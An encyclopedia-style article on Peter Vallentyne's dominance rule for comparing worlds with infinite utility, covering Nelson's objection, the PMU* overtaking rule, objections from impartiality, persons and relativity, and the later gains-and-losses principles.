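# Vallentyne's dominance approach to utilitarianism with infinite utility

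## Nelson's challenge and Vallentyne's 1993 rule

Vallentyne's dominance approach is a method in value theory for ranking actions, or whole worlds, that contain an infinite amount of good. Peter Vallentyne introduced it in 1993 in "Utilitarianism and Infinite Utility", which answered an argument against utilitarians in Nelson's *Utilitarian Eschatology* (1991). His rule says that one action has better consequences than another if, from some time on, its running total of good is always higher. "Dominance" here means staying ahead in this way across times, whereas decision theorists use the word for comparing risky options state by state. Vallentyne later worked with Shelly Kagan and Luc Lauwers on versions for other bearers of value, such as persons.

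Total utilitarianism holds that the value of an outcome is the sum of the utility in it, where utility means happiness or well-being and suffering counts as negative. In its traditional form, according to the abstract of Vallentyne's article on PhilArchive, an action is permissible if and only if it produces at least as much total utility as any alternative.

### An endless future

Adding up utilities works well as long as the sums are finite. Suppose that time has a first moment but no last one, and that an agent must choose between an action that yields 2 units of utility at every time and one that yields 1 unit at every time. The running totals are 2, 4, 6, … and 1, 2, 3, …, and both grow without bound. In standard mathematics, the two sums are the same infinity. They are also equal in Georg Cantor's theory of infinite numbers, which distinguishes larger and smaller infinities, because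 doubling the smallest infinite number gives the same number. One can match the two units at time 1 in the richer future with the single units at times 1 and 2 in the poorer one, the two at time 2 with those at times 3 and 4, and so on, with nothing left over on either side.

Such choices can be ordinary. Garcia and Nelson (1994), in *The Problem of Endless Joy*, mention the decision whether to have a child this year or next. The two possible children would be different people, with different preferences and different descendants, and if human generations never end, the effects of either decision may continue forever. Vallentyne (1994), in *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*, says that utilitarianism then seems to make all actions permissible, make all of them impermissible, or give no verdict. The result depends on whether equal infinities count as a tie for the greatest total, as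 a case with no greatest total, or as something the theory does not compare.

### Nelson's argument

Nelson ran the reasoning backwards, from the theory's verdicts to a conclusion about the future. In outline it goes like this:

1. What an agent ought to do depends on which of the available actions has the greatest total utility.
2. So a verdict that one particular action is permissible and another is not requires that one total exceed the other.
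3. Where the totals are infinite, neither exceeds the other.
4. Unless all experience of pleasure and pain ends at some time, or dwindles towards zero, the totals are infinite.
5. So if utilitarianism ever yields such a verdict, pleasure and pain must end or dwindle.

The conclusion concerns utilitarianism "when applied". By that, Garcia and Nelson explain, Nelson means the theory's account of obligation together with a judgement that some particular action is permissible or impermissible. (The dwindling must also be fast enough. Utilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … add up to 1, whereas 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … shrink towards zero as well and still have an infinite sum.)

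Someone who accepts utilitarianism and thinks it was wrong to break a certain promise is therefore committed to the claim that all feeling will someday end. Nelson named three beliefs that conflict with this implication, and argued that anyone who holds even one of them should find utilitarianism unacceptable: that evaluative claims cannot imply factual ones, that they cannot imply contingent facts about the future in particular, and that there will always be beings who feel pleasure or pain. Only the third is about how long the world will go on, so a critic with no opinion on cosmology can still use the other two.

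Bennett (1993), in *The Necessity of Moral Judgments*, concluded that consequentialist thinking presupposes a finite future. A consequentialist who came to believe that the morally relevant future is infinite would have to give up the idea of the overall value of an action's consequences, and would have no more general moral view to fall back on. Bennett traced the point to Anthony Quinton's remark that an action's consequences extend "indefinitely" into the future and so cannot be evaluated in total. Landesman (1995), in *Landesman Reviews Vallentyne*, doubted the attribution because an indefinite future is not necessarily infinite.

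The argument can be challenged at several points. Frances Howard-Snyder and Alastair Norcross regard consequentialism as a theory of the good with no account of right action, so Garcia and Nelson observe that they seem to reject the first step. That blocks the forecast, but the two endless futures still need ranking. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out to Garcia and Nelson that infinite totals are sometimes easy to compare. If one action leads to pleasure on balance forever and the other to pain on balance forever, the first is clearly better. This is right, but it helps only with such lopsided choices. Sobel also suggested turning to Abraham Robinson's non-standard analysis, a branch of mathematics in which twice an infinite number is larger than that number. Garcia and Nelson thought this might deserve attention but did not claim to have mastered it.

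Economists usually avoid infinite totals by discounting later utility. If each year's utility counts for 1 per cent less than the previous year's, the endless stream of 2s is worth 200 and the endless stream of 1s is worth 100. Vallentyne mentioned discounting in 1993 but did not pursue it. Garcia and Nelson objected that adding up benefits explains why a longer, stronger or more probable pleasure is preferable, but gives no reason to prefer a pleasure merely because it comes sooner. Replacing total utility with average utility or equality does not help either when the average or equal share is calculated from a total.

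### The rule

Vallentyne (2007), in *Answers to Five Questions on Normative Ethics*, recalls commenting on Nelson's paper in 1991 and then arguing that it is implausible to call neither of the two actions better. He rejects the third step. He accepts that time may be endless and that the sums may be the same infinity, and he keeps the principle that agents should produce as much utility as they can, but he denies that "more utility" has to mean "a larger sum".

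In its place he put a definition, PMU*, and a companion rule, U. Cain (1995), in *Infinite Utility*, an article critical of both, quotes them, and in slightly different words they come to this:

- **PMU***: Action a1 produces more utility than action a2 if and only if there is some time t after which the running total of a1 is greater than the running total of a2 at every later time.
- **U**: An action is permissible if and only if no alternative produces more utility.

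If S₁(T) and S₂(T) are the utility that a1 and a2 have produced up to time T, then a1 produces more if and only if there is a t such that S₁(T) > S₂(T) for all T > t. This rule ranks the stream of 2s above the stream of 1s, because their running totals are 2T and T, and the first is larger at every time.

Vallentyne defended the pair as seemingly necessary and sufficient to preserve the "coherence and spirit" of utilitarianism when utility is infinite. He reasoned that almost anyone drawn to traditional utilitarianism would, on reflection, want 2 units at every time to rank above 1 unit at every time. If so, comparing sums was just a convenient way to state a deeper commitment, and it fails when the sums are infinite. The argument depends on what one takes that commitment to include, and critics soon replied that it also includes impartiality between times and a concern for persons.

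One action need not be ahead at every single time, which would be a rare thing in practice. Vallentyne's own example compares a1, which yields 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, … with a2, which yields 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, … The running totals develop as follows:

| Time | Total of a1 | Total of a2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 13 | 22 | 21 |
| 20 | 36 | 28 |

After four times a1 is 8 units behind. It then gains one unit on a2 at each time, draws level at the twelfth, and leads from the thirteenth on, so by PMU* it produces more utility. The verdict would be the same however long the bad start lasted. Even if a2 had yielded 3 for the first million times, a1 would eventually have overtaken it.

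PMU* is transitive because if a1 leads a2 after time t, and a2 leads a3 after time s, then a1 leads a3 after the later of t and s. It also agrees with ordinary sums when only finitely many times have nonzero utility. After the last of those times, each action's running total equals its ordinary sum, so the action with the larger sum leads from then on.

The restriction to finitely many times leads to an awkward result for a rule meant to extend ordinary addition. Suppose one action yields 1 unit at the first time and nothing afterwards, while another yields 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. Both sums are 1, but the second action's running total is always less than 1, so by PMU* the first action produces more utility. The later principles of Vallentyne and Kagan avoid this result by requiring a lead of at least some fixed size.

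### Where the rule finds no winner

Suppose one action produces utilities 1, 0, 1, 0, … and another produces 0, 1, 0, 1, … Their running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, … and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, … At odd times the first action is ahead by one unit, and at even times the two are level. Neither action ever gets ahead and stays ahead, so neither produces more utility, and both are permissible under U if they are the only options.

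The two actions cannot be equally good. Suppose we add half a unit to the second action at the first time, so that it yields 1/2, 1, 0, 1, … This improved action is better than the original by PMU*, because its running total stays half a unit ahead forever. If the original two actions were equally good, the improved action should also be better than 1, 0, 1, 0, … But it is not, because its running total is half a unit behind at odd times and half a unit ahead at even times. The original two are therefore incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal, and U permits both.

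Landesman reviewed Vallentyne's 1994 defence of the rule and thought it the most promising solution so far, but had two complaints. One was about the word "more". If Achilles and the tortoise run laps forever, and Achilles is in front from some point on, it is reasonable to call him the winner, but only in the sense that he keeps ahead. Landesman thought Vallentyne should simply advise utilitarians to prefer actions that eventually keep ahead of the competition.

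Garcia and Nelson had raised a similar objection. Someone who reads two books a day forever reads faster than someone who reads one, but does not read a greater number. Vallentyne answered that if the faster reader takes every book in order and the slower reader takes only the even-numbered ones, the faster reader reads everything the slower one does and more besides. Landesman reversed the example by having the faster reader take only the odd-numbered books while the slower reader takes them all, so that the slower reader has the longer list. This seems to rule out the word "more", but it does little damage to Vallentyne's position. U has the same consequences under either description, and the open question is whether a utilitarian who follows it still counts as maximising anything.

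The other complaint is about options that get better without end. Suppose that for every whole number n an agent can choose an action that yields n units at every time. Whatever the agent picks, the next action up produces more by PMU*, so under U nothing is permissible. Vallentyne had hoped to save utilitarianism from bleak outcomes like this one. Landesman granted that Vallentyne had not set out to solve this problem, and that it does not depend on infinite amounts of good, since someone who can sell a car for any price below $1,000, but not for $1,000 itself, has no best choice either. The problem therefore arises for maximising theories in general, including ordinary utilitarianism. Landesman still thought that a good solution to one problem should solve both.

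Vallentyne discussed a version of the puzzle in *Infinity in ethics* (2001), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. At each time, an agent can either produce some value and stop, or wait and be able to produce more at the next time. An agent who always takes the better option waits forever and produces nothing. Vallentyne suggested assessing whole strategies and accepting any that produces enough value, which amounts to giving up U in such cases.

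### Earlier work in economics

Economists had met the problem long before. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, credit Frank Ramsey with discovering it in the 1920s, and add that the philosopher Krister Segerberg independently found it and proposed a solution in 1976. Economists wanted to compare plans for consumption over an endless horizon, when several feasible plans may each have an infinite sum. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* describes the best-known answer, the "overtaking criterion" that Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi proposed in 1965 and David Gale later refined. Landesman noted that Vallentyne devised his rule independently of this work, and Vallentyne thanked the philosopher John Broome for pointing it out to him. Vallentyne later wrote that the economists' solutions were similar to his own but "much more sophisticated".

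The difference shows in the two awkward cases above. Lauwers and Vallentyne state the economists' rule under the name "catching-up". To compare two streams, you subtract the second from the first at each time and keep a running total of the differences. The first stream is at least as good if and only if the lower limit of that total (roughly, the lowest level to which it keeps returning in the long run) is zero or more. For 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, … the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0, …, with a lower limit of 0. In the opposite direction the lower limit is −1. So the first stream is strictly better, whereas PMU* gave no winner. For the single unit against 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … the running total shrinks to zero in both directions, so the two streams are equally good, which matches their equal sums. Vallentyne had moved closer to this version by 2001, when the Routledge Encyclopedia of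 Philosophy entry stated the core idea with "at least as great" in place of "greater".

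## Objections from impartiality, persons and physics

In 1995 the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* published a short exchange on PMU*, Vallentyne's rule that the better action is the one whose running total of utility eventually becomes and stays higher. Luc Van Liedekerke argued that the rule is not impartial. Cain argued that it neglects persons and fits badly with relativity theory. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng replied to Van Liedekerke, and Vallentyne replied to both critics.

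### Rearranging an endless stream

Utilitarians give a benefit the same weight whoever receives it and whenever it comes. Van Liedekerke's complaint was that PMU* breaks this commitment. Consider two streams of utility:

- **A**: 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
- **B**: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

The running totals are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, … for A and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, … for B. A is one unit ahead at every time, so by PMU* it contains more utility. Yet both streams consist of infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, and reordering B is enough to turn it into A. Every 0 moves two places later, the first 1 moves one place earlier, and every other 1 moves two places earlier.

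The technical name for this kind of impartiality is anonymity, and it comes in two strengths:

- **Finite anonymity**: Swapping values among finitely many times does not change how good a stream is.
- **Unrestricted anonymity**: No rearrangement of values among times, even an infinite one, changes how good a stream is.

PMU* satisfies finite anonymity. After the last swapped time, the rearranged stream has the same running total as the original, so PMU* ranks both the same way against every other stream. A and B show that PMU* violates unrestricted anonymity.

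Any rule that favours A will do the same, and there is a strong reason to favour A: it is better than B at the first time and equal to it at every other time. Strong Pareto, the principle that a stream is better if it is nowhere worse and somewhere better, therefore ranks A above B, while unrestricted anonymity ranks them as equal. Lauwers and Vallentyne note that unrestricted anonymity also conflicts with Weak Pareto, which applies only when one option is better everywhere.

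Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, gives a related example. Delaying the stream 1, 2, 3, … by one period turns it into 0, 1, 2, 3, … Taking one unit away from every period produces the same stream, and that surely makes things worse. A theory that evaluates streams only by their numbers therefore has to treat the delay as a loss, even though it may seem that a mere delay should not matter.

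Ng (1995), in *Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility*, replied that utilitarians need only finite anonymity. A swap between two times makes no difference to the total, and neither does any finite number of swaps. An infinite rearrangement combines infinitely many of these zero differences, and Ng held that the result is mathematically indeterminate.

B illustrates this. Suppose we swap the values at times 1 and 2, then those at times 2 and 4, then those at times 4 and 6, and so on. The first swap gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so time 1 has gained a unit and time 2 has lost one. The second swap restores the unit at time 2 but takes one from time 4, and the third moves the loss to time 6. After any finite number of swaps, some time is still a unit short, and from that time on the running total equals B's. The loss disappears only when the whole infinite series of swaps is complete,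 and the result is A.

So it is coherent to accept every finite swap and reject the infinite one. It is less clear whether utilitarians should stop there, because the two kinds of anonymity coincide in a finite world and the tradition therefore gives little guidance about which to carry over. Lauwers (1997), in *Infinite utility: Insisting on strong monotonicity*, rejected finite anonymity as the right condition for infinite streams and proposed "fixed step anonymity", which allows infinitely many swaps as long as they stay within consecutive blocks of some fixed length. Swapping the two members of every pair turns 1, 0, 1, 0, … into 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so these streams are equally good, whereas PMU* leaves them incomparable. A is still better than B, because A's running total is one unit higher at the end of every block, and swaps within blocks can't change that. Lauwers constructed a criterion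 that combines the new condition with Strong Pareto. A utilitarian can therefore be more impartial than Ng required and still judge A better than B.

Ng also thought the problem has no practical importance, because the universe and its inhabitants will last for only a finite time and expected utility is therefore finite. But Ord points out that a future that is certain to end can still have an infinite expected length. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything between zero and 1 per cent. Each possible risk gives a finite expected duration, but the average of these durations is infinite because they grow without limit as the risk approaches zero.

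### The headache case

For his main objection, which does not concern rearrangement, Cain imagines two actions that would each create a world that starts with one person. The population triples at the end of every month, and everyone lives for eighty years and one month. A month with a headache counts as −1 and a month without one as +1.

- **Late headaches**: Each person has a good first month and then a headache for eighty years, for a lifetime total of 1 − 960 = −959.
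- **Early headaches**: Each person has a headache for the first month and then eighty good years, for a lifetime total of 960 − 1 = +959.

It seems obvious that early headaches are better. By PMU*, however, the late-headache action produces more utility, because most people at any given time are newcomers. When a population triples, at least two out of every three people are in their first month of life. The first five months go like this:

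| Month | People in their first month | Older people | Running total, late headaches | Running total, early headaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | −5 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | 14 | −14 |
| 5 | 54 | 27 | 41 | −41 |

The gap between the two totals keeps widening. Someone with an early headache has made up for it by the end of the second month and is well ahead after the third, but by then a much larger generation is having its own bad month. If births stopped, the last generation would live out its eighty good years, the early-headache total would overtake the other, and PMU* would give the right answer. With endless growth, the early-headache total never overtakes the other, although each life still goes well.

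I think it matters that the example is so tame.

Only finitely many people are alive at any one time, and all of them die. The objection does not require the same people to exist under both actions, since every life is good on balance under one action and bad on balance under the other.

In Cain's "sphere of suffering" example, infinitely many immortal people live at fixed places in an infinite universe, and a sphere one foot across grows by a foot a year. People inside the sphere suffer and people outside it are happy. Each person is happy for a finite time at most and then suffers forever, but at every moment infinitely many people are still outside. PMU* therefore ranks this above the reverse arrangement, in which everyone eventually becomes happy forever.

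Cain suggested that a utilitarian should first compare the options person by person and choose the one that is better for each individual, if there is one. PMU* would still have a role in some of the cases that this test leaves open. Suppose that the people around the sphere are mortals who live for exactly eighty years. Whether the suffering is inside or outside the sphere, infinitely many lives are good on balance and infinitely many are bad. In this case, Cain found it preferable, at least at first glance, to confine the suffering to the sphere, as PMU* recommends.

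The word "somewhere" matters because PMU* cannot settle all the open cases. The headache case shows this if we add a third option, with the same people, in which the first person loses 2,000 units over a lifetime, the second gains 2,000, and everyone else gets zero. This option is better for some people and worse for others than either headache action, so PMU* would decide. The third option's running total stays within fixed limits, while the late-headache total rises forever and the early-headache total falls forever. The combined rule would therefore rank the options in a cycle: late headaches above the third option, the third option above early headaches, and, comparing person by person, early headaches above late ones.

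A person-by-person test also needs the same people to exist in both outcomes. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, observe that climate policies change which people will exist and how many. There is then no natural way to pair the people under one policy with those under another. The three authors take this to support unrestricted anonymity, since a person's place in the list no longer identifies anyone in particular. Times are easier to match, because the year 2100 under one policy corresponds to the year 2100 under the other.

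### Whose time?

PMU* needs a running total for the whole world up to a given time. According to special relativity, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and neither is mistaken. The running total therefore depends on the observer's frame of reference.

Cain describes two endless series of events, C1, C2, C3, … and D1, D2, D3, … Every C is worth +1. D1 is worth −1/2, and every later D is worth −1. One action brings about both series and the other prevents both, so that its total is always zero. Both frames agree on the order within each series, but they match the series up differently:

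- **In one frame**, C1 happens together with D1, C2 with D2, and so on. The total is +1/2 after the first pair and stays there, because every later pair cancels out. Bringing the events about is better.
- **In the other frame**, D1 happens first and alone, then C1 together with D2, C2 with D3, and so on. The total begins at −1/2 and stays there. Preventing the events is better.

An action would then be right or wrong depending on the speed of the person judging it. Cain suggested that PMU* might apply only where its verdict is the same in all reference frames.

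Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, argues that this restriction is too strong. In one example, an everlasting civilisation lives on a planet called Erid, and a passing spacecraft can either leave it alone or stop to visit, which would slightly change the planet's motion. Nobody there would be better or worse off. But moving clocks run slow, so an observer at rest relative to the undisturbed planet finds that the disturbed one would produce value more slowly. If their relative speed were four-fifths of the speed of light, and the planet produced one unit of value a year by local clocks, this observer would count 50 units in 50 years on the undisturbed planet and only 30 on the disturbed one. An observer travelling with the disturbed planet finds the reverse. The disagreement arises at any relative speed above zero. If all frames had to agree, the two outcomes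 would be incomparable, even though it seems plain that they are equally good.

Wilkinson keeps the growing total but replaces stretches of time with regions of space and time on which all observers agree, chosen so that the options differ by only a finite amount of value within each region. Another option is to add up each life separately, since observers in different frames agree about what happens to a person over a lifetime. That would be a different rule from PMU*, but Cain's headache case already gives a reason to make this change.

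### Vallentyne's reply

Vallentyne agreed with Van Liedekerke that PMU* violates an anonymity condition and with Cain that it is not centred on persons, and he acknowledged that both points were important. According to Jonsson's *Infinite utility: counterparts and ultimate locations* (2021), he also accepted that the spirit of utilitarianism is person-centred. This weakens his 1993 claim that PMU* and its companion rule seem to be what preserves that spirit. But he denied that either objection makes the core idea less plausible than ranking outcomes by their sums.

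The comparison with sums supports Vallentyne on impartiality. Sums treat A and B as equal, as unrestricted anonymity requires, but they also treat 2 units at every time as equal to 1 unit at every time. He later wrote in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that dominance and neutrality under infinite reordering both seem central to additive theories, and he described their conflict as a genuine puzzle. Every extension of utilitarianism to infinite cases has to give up one of the two, so giving up neutrality does not amount to abandoning utilitarianism.

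The headache case is harder for him, since adding up whole lives gives the right answer there. But that answer depends on grouping by lives. The early-headache world contains infinitely many good months and infinitely many bad ones, and the total is plus infinity if we add life by life but minus infinity if we add calendar month by calendar month. A defender of sums must also decide what to add over, so Cain's objection counts against adding by times but leaves open whether a dominance rule could work with persons instead.

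According to Wilkinson's *Infinite aggregation* (2020), a theory can hold that a world is better if value increases in every region of space and time, or that it is better if value increases for every person, but it cannot hold both. Wilkinson argues that choosing persons also brings serious problems, including pairs of worlds that the theory cannot compare. Jonsson proposes a compromise in which the ultimate bearers of value are "people at times". Any dominance rule needs some such choice before it can rank worlds. PMU* also relies on the order of times, because a running total has to follow an order. Times are ordered from earlier to later, but it is doubtful that people have an order.

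## From times to any location of value

PMU* needs an order and a first time at which the running total starts. In 1997 Vallentyne and Kagan removed both requirements. They asked how a "finitely additive" theory of value should rank worlds with infinitely many locations. A location is whatever the theory attaches value to, such as a person, a time or a region of space. Lauwers and Vallentyne call a theory finitely additive if it ranks worlds with finitely many locations by the sum of the values at those locations. Utilitarianism is the standard example, with people as the locations and welfare as the value. A theory that added up beauty across regions of space would also be finitely additive, but an egalitarian theory would not, because it makes the value of a world depend on how equally people share what is good.

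### The Basic Idea and its extensions

Vallentyne and Kagan compared worlds on finite sets of locations, where ordinary addition works, and used the results to compare the worlds as wholes. Under their simplest principle, the **Basic Idea**, if two worlds have the same locations and one is better relative to every finite set of them, then that world is better overall.

For an additive theory, one world is better than another relative to every finite set of locations exactly when it is better at every location, so the Basic Idea amounts to Weak Pareto. It ranks 2 units at every time above 1 unit at every time, even if time has no beginning. PMU* cannot do this, because both running totals are already infinite at any moment. The Basic Idea also works when the locations are people, because it does not require locations to be ordered. In Cain's headache case, every person is better off with the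 early headache, so this version gives the right answer.

A single exception is enough to defeat it. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, gives the example of an immortal person whose days contain either 2, 2, 2, 2, … or 1, 3, 1, 1, … units of well-being. The stream of 2s seems clearly better, but it is worse relative to the set that contains only the second day, so the Basic Idea does not apply. The next principle allows for such exceptions:

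- **SBI1**: Suppose that two worlds have the same locations. Suppose also that one can enlarge any finite set of locations to a finite set on which the first world leads by at least some fixed amount k, and that it keeps a lead of at least k however one enlarges the set further. Then the first world is better.

In Bostrom's example, it is enough to enlarge the set to three days. Any set of three or more days includes at most one on which the stream of 2s is a unit behind and at least two on which it is a unit ahead, so it leads by at least 1. SBI1 also reproduces the verdict in Vallentyne's 1993 example, where one action falls 8 units behind over the first four times and then gains one unit at each later time. Once a set includes nine of the later times, that action is ahead on it and on every larger set that contains it, regardless of the order of the times.

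The margin k prevents the mistake that PMU* makes when it ranks 1, 0, 0, … above 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … despite their equal sums. Comparing finite sets without a margin would give the same ranking, because any finite set that includes the first location contains 1 unit in 1, 0, 0, … and less than 1 in the other stream. But the lead is 1/2 on the first location, 1/4 on the first two and 1/8 on the first three, and for any positive k, adding enough locations brings it below k. SBI1 therefore does not rank 1, 0, 0, … higher.

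Bostrom's next pair is beyond SBI1:

- 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, …
- 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, …

The stream of 4s and 0s is one unit ahead on every odd-numbered day and two units behind on every even-numbered day. Any finite set of days can be expanded with enough odd days to put this stream ahead, or enough even days to put it behind. PMU* does rank the pair, because the running totals are 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, … and 4, 4, 8, 8, 12, …, and the stream of 3s and 2s leads from the fourth day on. If the person has always existed, however, there is no first day, and PMU* no longer ranks the streams.

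Vallentyne and Kagan's stronger principle, **SBI2**, covers both versions. It has the same form as SBI1 but considers only bounded regions, which in the case of days means unbroken stretches. Every stretch of four days or more contains at least one unit more in the stream of 3s and 2s, wherever the stretch begins, so that stream is better. Nobody can now tip the balance by picking out odd days. The restriction makes sense only if the locations have a natural order, which Vallentyne and Kagan thought was arguably true of times and regions of space but not of people. (Bostrom doubts that utilitarians can give such an order any moral weight.)

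### The infinite soccer team

All these principles imply Weak Pareto, and the mathematician Joel David Hamkins and the philosopher Barbara Montero rejected it. Hamkins and Montero (2000), in *With infinite utility, more needn't be better*, imagine a soccer team with one player for every whole number, positive, negative and zero. Each player's talent equals the number:

…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose an infinite team has exactly one player at each level of talent, and a trainer offers to raise every player's talent by one unit. Weak Pareto implies that this would improve the team. But the team would still have exactly one player at each level, so Hamkins and Montero conclude that it would be no better. They hold that only the pattern of value matters, a principle that Lauwers and Vallentyne call Isomorphism. For locations without an order, such as people, this principle implies unrestricted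 anonymity. For times, it covers only rearrangements that preserve the intervals between them.

Lauwers and Vallentyne first ask what the locations are. Suppose that each player improves by one unit and then takes over the position of the teammate who used to be one unit better. Every position now has the same talent as before, and they agree that this team has not improved. But if everyone stays put, talent rises at every position, and Weak Pareto and Isomorphism really do conflict. Their argument for Weak Pareto concerns this version. It assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, and it has three further premises:

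- **Sum**: If the values in each of two worlds have a finite sum, the sums determine the ranking.
- **Loose Pareto**: If two worlds have the same locations and the first is nowhere worse, the first is at least as good.
- **Zero Independence**: Adding the same values to two worlds, location by location, does not change how they rank.

Where locations have no natural order, the sum that Sum relies on exists only if every order of adding gives the same result. The series 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/5 + … comes to about 0.307 as written, but rearranging its terms can make it add up to infinity. If these terms were different people's welfare levels, the world's welfare would have no sum.

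The derivation begins with a team of beginners, who have talent 0 at every position. A trainer raises the talent at one position by one unit. The team's total talent is now 1 instead of 0, so by Sum the team has improved. The trainer then raises every other position by one unit too. By Loose Pareto, this team is at least as good as the team with one improved position, so by transitivity it is better than the team of beginners. Hamkins and Montero have to agree, because they accept every principle used so far.

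Zero Independence extends the result to their own team. Subtracting each position's old talent from both teams leaves the old team with 0 everywhere and the trained team with 1 everywhere. Since 1 everywhere is better than 0 everywhere, the trained team is better than the old one.

The same reasoning yields Strong Pareto. Suppose one world is nowhere worse than another and is better by d units at some location. By Sum, a world with d units at that location and 0 elsewhere is better than a world of zeros. By Loose Pareto, a world whose values are the differences between the original two is at least as good as the world with d units, so it is also better than the world of zeros. Zero Independence then implies that the first original world is better than the second.

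Lauwers and Vallentyne acknowledge that a critic can deny Zero Independence. They defend it on the grounds that additive theories always satisfy it in finite worlds, where one can check whether the differences between two worlds add up to more than zero instead of comparing their totals. Zero Independence also makes the zero point of each location's scale irrelevant. If someone's welfare is 10 in one world and 5 in another, moving the zero point so that these become 7 and 2 should not affect the ranking.

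This does not settle the dispute, because additive theories also always satisfy Isomorphism in finite worlds. Lauwers and Vallentyne reply that two finite worlds can never match in pattern while one has more value at every location. They find it implausible that two infinite worlds related in both ways are equally good, but that is close to restating Weak Pareto. A better reason to side with them is that an additive theory should not make the value of a uniform gain depend on what people already had. Hamkins and Montero have to accept that an extra unit of talent for everyone improves a team of beginners but does not improve a team with talents …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …

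### Gains and losses

The same premises lead to a rule that is much easier to apply than SBI1. To compare world U with world V, subtract V's value from U's at each location. Let G be the sum of all the gains, and let L be the sum of all the losses, which is zero or negative. There are four cases:

| G | L | Verdict | Example: U against V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | U is at least as good if and only if G + L ≥ 0 | 0, 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, … against 1, 1, 1, 1, … |
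| Infinite | Finite | U is better | 2, 2, 2, 2, … against 1, 3, 1, 1, … |
| Finite | Infinite | V is better | 1, 1, 1, 1, … against 2, 2, 2, 2, … |
| Infinite | Infinite | None | 2, 0, 2, 0, … against 1, 1, 1, 1, … |

In the top row, the differences are −1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which sum to zero, so the two worlds are equally good even though both have infinite totals. SBI1 cannot be used to show this because it only gives conditions for one world being better than another.

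Lauwers and Vallentyne prove that the new rule and SBI1 agree exactly on when one world is better than another. If the losses are finite and the gains exceed them, one can enlarge any finite set of locations until its gains outweigh all the losses, and adding more locations cannot reverse this. If the losses are infinite, one can always add losing locations until the gains no longer outweigh the losses. Lauwers and Vallentyne suggest that future discussion should drop SBI1's "complex and arcane language" in favour of gains and losses.

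The rule also matches a stricter version of the economists' catching-up criterion, which ranks two worlds only if the criterion holds for every possible listing of the locations. This requirement is necessary when the locations are people, because no single listing of people is the correct one. Suppose that infinitely many people gain one unit and infinitely many others lose one. The running total grows without limit if we list two winners for every loser, but falls without limit if we list two losers for every winner.

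Lauwers and Vallentyne think that when locations have no natural order, two worlds are incomparable if going from one to the other brings both infinite gains and infinite losses. They derive this from a further principle, which they find plausible but do not defend. It says that if a world is better than V, it remains better than V after any number of transfers, even infinitely many, from its locations with positive value to its locations with negative value, as long as no transfer takes a location past zero.

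Suppose a world with infinitely many people at +1 and infinitely many at −1 were better than a world where everyone is at 0. Let each person at +1 give one unit to a different person at −1, with the recipients chosen so that infinitely many people at −1 receive nothing. Each giver and recipient ends up at 0, so the resulting world contains only 0s and −1s. It is therefore worse than the world of zeros, which contradicts the principle. Reversing all the signs shows that the world of zeros is not better either. The two worlds cannot be equally good, since a small bonus for one person in the mixed world would then make it better and lead to the same contradiction.

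### Worlds with different people

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call this approach **Sum of Differences** and trace it to the papers of 1997 and 2004. One outcome is better than another if the differences in value at each location add up to a positive number, or to plus infinity, whatever order they are added in. If they add up to zero in every order, the outcomes are equally good. For example, subtracting 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … from 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … gives the differences −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, … These add up to 1, so 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … is better. They report that almost every proposal for extending impartial, additive theories to infinite worlds implies Sum of Differences for its preferred kind of location. The three exceptions they know of all violate Pareto.

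Their version also drops the requirement that both worlds have the same locations by counting a missing location as zero. An extra person whose life is worth 5 units is then a gain of 5. This works well if only finitely many people exist in just one of the worlds, but much less well if the whole later population is different. In Garcia and Nelson's example of having a child this year or next, the two lines of descendants could both go on forever without having anyone in common. Suppose that every life in one line is worth 2 units and every life in the other is worth 1. With people as the locations, one line counts as an infinite gain and the other as an infinite loss, so Sum of Differences gives no verdict.

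Vallentyne and Kagan's most general principle, GM, ranks some pairs of worlds with different locations if there is a natural measure of distance between locations. In *Utilitarianism in Infinite Worlds* (2000), Hamkins and Montero argue that GM contradicts basic utilitarian ideas, including that adding utility makes a world better.

### Why gaps remain

A complete ranking of infinite streams would cover the remaining pairs, and the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that at least one such ranking satisfies Strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, sketches the proof. The proof starts with an incomplete ranking that puts one stream above another if, after a rearrangement of finitely many values, it is nowhere worse and somewhere better. A lemma then guarantees that all the missing comparisons can be filled in consistently.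 The lemma depends on the axiom of choice, which asserts that one can pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking. So the proof does not show how the completed ranking orders the pairs that were originally missing.

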